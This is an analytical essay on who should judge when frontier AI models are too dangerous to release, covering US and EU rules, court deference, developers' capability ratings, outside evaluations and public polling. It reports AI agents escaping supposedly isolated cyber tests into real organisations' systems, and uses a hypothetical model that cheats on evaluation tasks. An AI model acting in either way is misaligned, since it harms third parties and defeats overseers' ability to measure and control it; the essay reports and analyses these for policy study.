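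The federal government has mostly relied on cooperation. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 lets a public official decide which models it covers, which sets a kind of danger level, but the only direct consequence is an invitation to submit those models for testing. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the president. No court can enforce it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the accord as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

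According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, the November elections improved the prospects for stronger legislation because Democrats won widely and public concern about AI had grown. At the end of that month, members of Congress were negotiating over three bills that Amodei supported and that they hoped to attach to a defence bill. All three would tighten export controls on American technology such as AI chips. They could slow foreign developers, but they wouldn't set a rule for when an American model is too dangerous to release.

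The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

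Even so, a company that signs the accompanying Code of Practice defines its own risk levels and its own criteria for which are acceptable. It promises to go ahead with a model only if the risks meet those criteria, and it sends the Commission a report on the model. Officials can reject the company's reasoning, but the company does not need their approval before launching the model.

| Rule | Who sets the danger level | Can officials stop a release? |
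|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Developers | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers | No |
| US order of June 2026 | A public official, for cyber capabilities | No, testing is voluntary |
| White House accord, 2026 | Developers | No |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers, subject to the Commission's objections | Yes, by restriction or recall |

The American entries describe powers under each rule, and an administration may have others. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off two models for everyone because of the government's instruction about foreign nationals, although neither state law nor the voluntary testing scheme provided for such a step.

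### The deference courts give to agencies

American law has a tradition of deferring to expert predictions about danger. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction that boards licensing nuclear power stations should assume no radioactive material would escape from buried waste. A lower court had rejected the assumption because so much about long-term burial was uncertain. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

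The judges examined the Commission's reasoning. They noted that it had acknowledged the uncertainty and explained its choice, and that it had probably overestimated other releases of radiation, which helped to balance an optimistic assumption about burial. Later the same month, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Court ruled against a safety agency that had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had not adequately explained why it didn't consider requiring airbags alone.

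*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned a different kind of deference. For forty years, under *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Courts can still defer to an agency's factual findings and policy choices, and Congress can still expressly leave some decisions to an agency. In 2025 the Court relied on *Baltimore Gas* again, in a case about the environmental review of a railway in Utah.

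Suppose Congress let an agency block any model that gives "significant help" with biological weapons, and the agency blocked Heron. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide what "significant help" means, unless the law left that definition to the agency. The judge would still be reluctant to overrule the agency's findings about what Heron can do.

Heron's developer could not claim the same deference for its own determination. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received it because Congress had given it the authority to decide, and because it had to build a public record, give reasons and answer to a court. In Walzer's terms, it had authorisation as well as knowledge. If victims of an attack sued Heron's developer for negligence, the court would hear the developer's biologists as witnesses for one side, and the victims could call their own experts.

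Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess decisions that company directors make honestly and with reasonable care. But the rule protects directors mainly against claims by shareholders, whose money they manage. It doesn't give directors the authority to decide how much danger people outside the company should bear.

### Proposals for outside control

Most current proposals would have someone outside the company at least check its determinations. They differ over who would check them and whether that person could stop a release.

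Amodei wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" and judge safety practices independently. They would learn of a danger almost as soon as the developer did. But access alone wouldn't give them the power to act on it, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can control what they publish.

In 2026 METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, examined part of Anthropic's August risk report with access to a great deal of private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, and METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material.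 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the many cuts made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His second reason has some force, but it doesn't explain why the company should decide what to remove. A law could require evaluators to send the full findings to an agency, which would choose what to publish.

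On the same day as Amodei's November essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common industry standards that would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman think society should decide how far AI may surpass people, but that they left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Unless these questions are answered, a committee of developers could end up making the decision instead.

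They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>n</sub>, then

perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/9 has a perplexity of 6, as if it were choosing each time among six equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because those values come from its internal code. Perplexity could at best show that a model deserves closer examination, since two models that predict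 text equally well may differ greatly in how much they help an attacker.

A third approach relies on private verification. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection if victims sued them. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct. Private bodies can hire specialists faster than most governments. But if developers can choose between certifiers, the certifiers have a reason to be lenient, and legal protection would make a lenient certificate more valuable. A register would make misconduct easier to trace but would not remove that incentive.

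The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) doubts that a new private auditing industry is necessary. Commenting on a proposal for compulsory federal testing, it notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could perhaps assess them faster and more independently than auditors starting from scratch.

Its other criticism concerns the powers of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body. Under the proposal, the centre would evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. Suppose developers submit ten models in three months and the centre can finish four evaluations. The other six would reach the public without a completed test. A licensing system, which requires approval before release, would make those six wait. When the agency is understaffed,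 licensing harms developers and patients who might have benefited from the delayed models, while a deadline puts potential victims of untested models at risk.

Amodei has moved towards licensing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he called for compulsory testing for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated research. In November he asked for testing by agencies or organisations they license, and for a power to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching safety improvements. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, and an agency could extend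 the wait.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to shut it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his complaint that established laboratories could write the rules and then afford the lawyers to comply with them. Officials could indeed serve the companies they regulate, and a government could use licensing to punish a company it dislikes. Courts could limit both dangers if the law set clear grounds for refusing a licence and required written reasons, but these checks would be much weaker if the reasons were classified. The complaint about established companies is weaker against rules that apply only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train.

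Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that publishing safety practices is no longer enough and that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless it passes a law at least as strong. The company has an interest in the details of any such law, so its proposals deserve close examination, though many of them would reduce its own power.

### How decisions are made in practice

Formal rules reveal little about what happens inside a company when a test result is alarming and a launch is near. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's framework sets out who should advise and who should decide, but it doesn't show how long they talked, what evidence they disputed or whether anyone changed their mind.

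Anthropic commissions an outside check roughly once a year on whether it followed its main procedures, but not on whether the resulting decisions were good. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls" on what the policy means, so two officers could follow every procedure and reach opposite conclusions. Who holds formal power may also differ from who decides in practice, since a board may never use its power to reverse a release and an adviser without a vote may get their way every time.

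## How well developers' judgements of danger have held up

Deferring to developers makes sense only if their judgements are usually right. Their record is hard to assess because, in several of the best-documented cases, the company said it did not know whether its model had crossed the threshold.

### Claude Opus 4 and the safeguards it may have needed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of filters, monitoring and defences against theft. Its policy at the time required them unless the company could show that a model was well short of the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, and that it might remove them if further testing showed it did not.

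The system card shows why Anthropic was unsure. Its main biological tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's limit | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of planning by novices | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable, 5 times or more is a significant extra risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
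| Questions about weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans and found critical failures in all of them.

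The ratio of 2.53 was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company treated it as too close to the limit to rule out the danger. That was reasonable, because each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. At the extremes of both margins, the ratio could have been as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). Staff who worried more about needless restrictions could still have cited the same ratio as reassurance.

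In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) were puzzled by the upper limit of five times the control group's score. The control group scored 25%, so the limit would be 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic had not published the scale, so Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether any model could have reached the limit in that trial.

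The decision also had a practical motive. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the safeguards before it had a model that required them, and that launching Opus 4 with them gave staff a chance to practise. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that when the company was unsure, it wanted "to bias towards caution".

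The developer deferred to others on some weapons. For chemical weapons, it ran no tests of its own and drew on analysis by British and American government institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested the model for nuclear and radiological risks but, to protect secrets, shared only general findings with the company, which did not publish them.

In September 2025, Anthropic still described Opus 4's safeguards as a precaution. By June 2026 it had put the same kind of filter on all its recent frontier models, so whether Opus 4 had needed one no longer mattered much in practice.

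### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

In July 2025 OpenAI gave a "High" rating for biological and chemical capability to ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it thought a series of small improvements could take a model over it.

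This is a good reason for caution, since a developer that waited for one dramatic jump might never see one. It also means nobody can say which model crossed the threshold.

The tests were inconclusive. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests, and rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would help graduate students considerably, but that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgement. Some of its mistakes could have set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

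In a separate trial, people with scientific training outside biology took written quizzes about two biological agents. With ChatGPT agent they averaged 50.5% on one quiz and 36.9% on the other, compared with 44.7% and 37.8% without it. OpenAI concluded that the system had no large effect. But these volunteers used a version with safeguards, so the result is better evidence about that version than about what the model could do without them.

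A month later OpenAI gave its GPT-5 reasoning model the same rating for the same reason. *Risky Business*, by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent "High" without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same.

OpenAI was slower to apply the rating to cyberattacks. In November 2025 it placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for writing software, below "High", but expected models to reach that level soon. In February 2026 it applied the rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, again as a precaution. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that this was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's main cyber tests. OpenAI said passing them was necessary but not sufficient for "High", because the simulated targets lacked the defences and clutter of a real network.

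The measured change from the previous model was small. GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for a "High" rating. On OpenAI's consistency test, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI ran each of the test's 34 challenges three times, so the difference is about three more successes in 102 attempts. The two models did equally well on a set of professional hacking puzzles. OpenAI's staff had to choose a cut-off somewhere, but a slightly different choice could have changed the rating.

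Anthropic and OpenAI had both predicted that their next models might cross a threshold, Anthropic when it launched the model before Opus 4 and OpenAI with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These predictions look accurate, but each company also decided whether its own prediction had come true.

A precautionary rating is also very hard to prove wrong. If GPT-5.3-Codex turned out to be incapable of a serious attack, OpenAI could fairly reply that it had never claimed the model was capable of one. The ratings are evidence that the companies were careful on these occasions, but they don't show that staff can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

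### Anthropic's declining certainty in 2026

Developers risk more credibility when they judge a model to be below a threshold than above it, because an attack could prove them wrong. Anthropic made several such judgements in 2026, with decreasing confidence in the hardest cases.

In June Anthropic released one model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, and a few trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of them. Anthropic treated the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, but judged that it fell short of the higher threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" attackers with ample resources.

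That admission is awkward because Anthropic had rewritten the higher threshold only a few weeks earlier. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, records that the old wording covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert support, and that Anthropic called the change a clarification. Someone applying the old wording in June could have argued that "significantly uplift" described a model over the threshold, if the help extended to novel weapons.

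In September Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below the same threshold "with some uncertainty", and gave its public version the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic thought a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, would give limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons, but was uncertain about its effect on others.

Admitting uncertainty makes these determinations more credible, since a company that only wanted to reassure people would be unlikely to publish its doubts. It also weakens the case for deferring to the company, because readers learn that informed people could have reached a different conclusion.

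### What outside reviewers could check

In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined the biological evaluations of eight developers. They thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding its safeguards to Opus 4, although the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. The tests were also too uncertain to rule this out.

Models had reached or passed expert scores on most of the published question sets, and these high scores were difficult to interpret. They could mean that the models were dangerous or that the questions were unlike real laboratory work, whereas low scores would have been reassuring. Developers had described their other tests so briefly that outsiders could do little more than trust them. Some secrecy was sensible, since details could help an attacker, but Ho and Berg thought that developers also left out information that seemed harmless,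 such as the range of possible scores.

Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from four of the eight developers. A month later, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. The companies that published the most alarming results were therefore among those that had tested most thoroughly, and a developer's record can be free of mistaken determinations because it never tested its models.

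Outsiders can check cyber capabilities more easily, because they can test a model on a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026. In some of its attempts, the model completed a long simulated attack on a company's network, which no earlier model had managed in the institute's tests. This supported Anthropic's view that the model was unusually capable. Nobody was actively defending the simulated network, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected organisation.

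Government testers and companies can agree about a capability and still not know how much harm it would cause. Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. When the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the system appeared to change partway through and began answering quickly after very little reasoning. Its scores on some questions fell below an older model's.

### A trial with real laboratory work

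The best outside evidence on biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the volunteers worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps needed to make a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and the scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

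Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

This result was surprising because Opus 4 was among the models available, and in Anthropic's planning trial it had more than doubled people's scores. But writing a plan is a different task from keeping cells alive. When volunteers with AI had to assemble genetic material, the models gave many of them wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Volunteers who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

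The models may still have helped volunteers in the trial. Among those with AI, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the AI group generally got further through the individual steps. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and more than a doubling.

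The main comparison also had much less statistical power than intended, because so few people succeeded. According to Hong and colleagues, if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The result neither refutes nor confirms Anthropic's determination that it could not rule out significant help to novices from Opus 4, because the trial could not rule out such help either. But the result does count against treating high test scores as proof that a novice with a chatbot could do the laboratory work.

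Anthropic deserves some credit for supporting research that could have undermined its warnings. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), it reported that its own eight-person laboratory pilot had found no benefit from AI, and said it was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

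### Why an old trial cannot clear a new model

The volunteers finished in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. By June, Anthropic was describing models considerably more capable than Opus 4. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, and note that newer systems designed for biology make fewer of the kinds of errors that held their volunteers back.

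More practised users might have got more help from the same models. The volunteers had four hours' training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Software that connected a model to automated laboratory equipment could also remove some of the manual work.

The trial can't refute a developer's claim that a 2026 model would have helped more, but none of this shows that the claim is true. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published, so for recent models the choice is mostly between written tests, which are faster but less realistic, and the judgement of the people who ran them.

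### One model and three results

Even a careful outside evaluator sometimes has to make a judgement that decides the result. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's attempts.

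An evaluator must decide, for example, how to score a model that gets the required result by exploiting a flaw in the test. Suppose Heron tries ten tasks that would each take a person about 50 hours. It completes three as intended, cheats on four and fails three. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, Heron's success rate is 30% and its time horizon is below 50 hours. If the evaluator discards the four attempts that involved cheating, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, and the horizon is 50 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 50 hours.

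Each rule has sensible arguments for it. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but an attacker wouldn't care how it got the result. The choice depends partly on which error matters more, as Douglas found with the rat livers.

METR's highest figure is at least 24 times its lowest. Anthropic estimated in June that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months, and at that rate a 24-fold increase would take about a year and a half. If a government set a threshold of 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall well below it under one scoring rule and far above it under another. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It published all three values, so readers could at least see how much the result depended on the scoring.

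### Tests that were not isolated

In 2026 developers also wrongly believed that some of their tests were separate from real computer systems, which should have been much easier to judge than a model's danger to the world.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

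Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest of these tests took place in April. In September, Reuters reported that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

These incidents undermine the argument that developers deserve deference because they know their own systems best, though they don't show that either company misjudged whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Whether a test can reach the outside world is a factual question that engineers can investigate, and the companies had strong reasons to get it right. In OpenAI's case, the victim raised the alarm before the company knew that its agents were involved.

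The companies' later conduct was more reassuring. OpenAI let METR investigate and publish its findings, and Anthropic reported its own incidents. But outside inspection before the tests might have found the faults without harm to strangers. An inspector would only need to check an assumption that the developers had stopped questioning, which doesn't require knowing more about the models than they do.

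### Experts who disagree and forecasts that miss

Independent experts are an imperfect remedy because they disagree widely and have also made large errors. Before the results of the laboratory trial came in, specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) expected 27% of volunteers to complete the core tasks with AI and 12% without it. Both estimates were too high, and the large benefit they predicted did not appear. Hong and colleagues had themselves planned for 40.4% and 18.8%. They had also expected growing cells to be especially hard for beginners, but it was easier than they thought.

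Experts have tended to make the opposite mistake about AI's general progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, said in 2026 that recent scores on standard tests suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating that progress. The same person can make both mistakes, by underestimating how quickly a model will learn to answer questions and overestimating how much the answers will help a beginner in a laboratory.

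The experts also differ over how soon far more powerful systems will arrive. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it comes before 2100. The paper defined this as a system that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a roughly 60% chance that an AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. He was forecasting a narrower achievement, so he and the median expert could both be right, but they would probably give a legislature very different advice about how urgently to act.

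In biology, much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words. Sceptics think most novices will fail without it, whatever a chatbot tells them. Some of the experts Anthropic surveyed thought others overstated this barrier. The laboratory trial partly supported both sides, since many beginners learned to grow cells without a teacher but very few completed the whole sequence.

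A legislature that ignored developers and polled outside experts would therefore still get conflicting and sometimes badly mistaken advice. The outside experts' poor forecasts are a reason to pay for direct tests, but they don't show that a company's own forecasts are any better.

### Reasons to understate danger and to overstate it

Ho and Berg point out that a developer can gain by testing or reporting too little, because a finding of danger leads to extra safeguards. Safeguards cost money, delay launches and annoy customers when a filter blocks an innocent question.

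A developer can also gain by exaggerating a model's dangers. A model described as almost too dangerous to sell sounds more impressive than an ordinary one, and that may attract investors and customers. Fear of AI may also lead to costly rules that keep newcomers out.

OpenAI's statements about GPT-5.3-Codex varied with the audience. In the system card, the company said it could not be certain the model had "High" cyber capabilities. But Sam Altman's post on X about the launch called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He may have been abbreviating, since OpenAI was treating the model as "High". Still, a reader of the post would have thought the company had established that the model reached that level, which its own staff said they had not done.

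Developers have replies to both suspicions. Anthropic says its aim is "not alarmism". It says biological catastrophes are unlikely but would be extremely severe, and that its own staff disagree about the size of the risk. It notes that every frontier developer with a published safety framework includes biological risk. To avoid understating danger, Anthropic tests versions of its models without safeguards and shares its full assessment with outside testers. OpenAI counts a refusal in its biological tests as a success for the model, so that refusals don't make the model look less capable than it is.

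These practices make deliberate understatement harder, but outsiders mostly have to trust that the companies follow them. The argument that all developers worry about biology is weaker, because they may share the same incentives and read the same research.

Developers' interests in understating and overstating danger don't necessarily cancel out, because a precautionary rating can serve both. With such a rating, a company attracts attention for having built something powerful and can still sell the model after adding a filter.

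### Harm that leaves no record

A developer's track record is weak evidence of how well it judges dangerous capabilities, because catastrophes are rare even when people misjudge the risk. Suppose a developer wrongly clears ten models, and each gives attackers a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in the following year. If the chances are independent, the probability of no catastrophe that year is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%, so the developer would probably have a clean record despite misjudging all ten models.

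There is even less evidence to examine when a developer withholds a model. If no attack occurs, the decision may have prevented one, or there may never have been a danger. It is also hard to identify the patients the model would have helped.

Outsiders can still verify some of the steps behind a decision. If a withheld model has found a serious flaw in a widely used program, the program's maintainers can confirm that the flaw is real. That would show that the model could find such flaws, but not how many attackers would have used this capability or whether the flaws would have been repaired before they were exploited.

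## What surveys and deliberation experiments show about public judgement

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 leave little doubt that most Americans want the government to restrain AI developers. It is harder to tell how much danger they would accept, or whether they would judge a model like Heron sensibly if they had time to study it. Researchers have come closer to answering the last question by giving groups of citizens information, experts to question and time to talk.

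### Speed, rules and who should make them

After the November 2026 elections, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. A slight majority of respondents to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published in March, said AI was developing faster than they had expected. According to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025.

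Support for regulation is wider still. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports an October survey of 2,000 American adults by Demand Progress, a campaign group. In it, 76% said companies should be "required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public", 12% disagreed and 12% were unsure. In the published list, this question follows one about AI being used to develop weapons or blackmail users, which could have influenced the answers if interviewers asked the questions in that order. *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, includes a YouGov poll in which 87% of Britons backed a similar law.

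People mostly keep this view when a pollster mentions a downside. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development, and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative. A forced choice is a better test than asking people whether they agree with a policy, because many people agree out of politeness, but the advocacy group also chose the alternatives.

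Some of the most striking figures are hard to interpret. Austin reports that 63% of Americans favour a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards can be put in place. Someone who objects only to a data centre in their town could support this pause, and so could someone who fears a pandemic.

There is much less agreement about who should be in charge. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports little agreement on this among the voters Fox polled in December, although by the following May 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Rose's *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI. Democrats and independents trusted the government least,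 which Rose thinks was probably because Republicans were running it. Yet voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. These answers are compatible if people want an agency whose experts do not take orders from politicians. But "independent experts" is an appealing answer partly because it doesn't specify who would appoint or pay them.

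AI experts are more optimistic about the technology than the public but have similar views on regulation. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to benefit the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more about government regulation not going far enough than about it going too far. The same year, Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Between 51% and 78% of them, depending on the type of risk, favoured thresholds set by third parties. These experts would apparently not have left Heron's threshold to its developer, although the third party could be either a committee of scientists or a parliament.

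### How much risk people would accept

A risk threshold depends on how many expected deaths people would tolerate in exchange for AI's benefits, but pollsters do not appear to have asked about this. They have instead asked how likely a catastrophe is. In a British survey by the polling company Public First, included in PauseAI's list, people put the probability of human extinction from AI at 9%. Someone who gives that estimate might consider a 1% chance intolerable or accept 9% for the sake of medical progress.

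The demand for proof of safety does not reveal a person's cut-off either. The public health official, whose cut-off is 1%, and the cancer researcher, whose cut-off is 10%, could both tell Demand Progress that companies should prove their systems safe and still disagree about releasing Heron.

An unprepared answer can reliably show the direction of someone's concern, and therefore whether a policy would surprise or anger them, but not how they would make a trade-off they have never considered. "Slower development" is an abstract downside, and people might answer differently if the pollster described a cancer drug arriving two years late. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that polls are sensitive to wording and usually collect only a few judgements from each person.

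Many respondents know little about AI. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March, 22% had heard little or nothing about it. General attitudes to AI also seem to affect answers about rules. Gallup found that 56% of those who wanted to develop AI as fast as possible trusted it at least somewhat to make fair decisions, compared with 30% of those who wanted to keep safety and data security rules. People who use AI trust it more, so support for strict rules could fall as more people use it, even if the models become more dangerous.

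The Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave respondents background on AI before asking for their opinions, to get more considered answers. The University of Maryland (2025), where the programme is based, reported that majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation but still favoured five proposals before Congress to regulate AI. So people can still support regulation after hearing the case against it, although reading two arguments on a screen is very different from questioning a biologist.

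### Whether people believe experts and accept decisions

Even if voters prefer independent experts, they may disagree about who is an expert. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed Americans the photograph and credentials of an invented scientist with a doctorate from a leading university. Some participants read a passage in which he described climate change as a serious danger, and others read one in which he called the evidence for it uncertain. The researchers did the same with nuclear waste and laws on carrying concealed guns. People were much more likely to consider the scientist an expert when his conclusion matched their political and cultural values.

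The participants also disagreed about what most scientists believed. Few saw themselves as rejecting expert consensus, because each side thought the consensus supported it. If AI became as divisive as climate change, voters who disliked a finding about Heron might likewise decide that the biosecurity team were not proper experts. AI is not yet that divisive in the United States, where, according to Wiblin, Republicans and Democrats feel roughly the same about it.

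In a study of 10,527 people in 27 countries, Bojana Večkalov and colleagues (2024) told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing climate change. This corrected many people's underestimates of the agreement and slightly increased their belief in climate change and worry about it, but it did not directly increase their support for public action. A similar statement about Heron would presumably affect legislators' votes less than their beliefs about what biologists think. AI specialists often disagree too much for such a statement to be possible.

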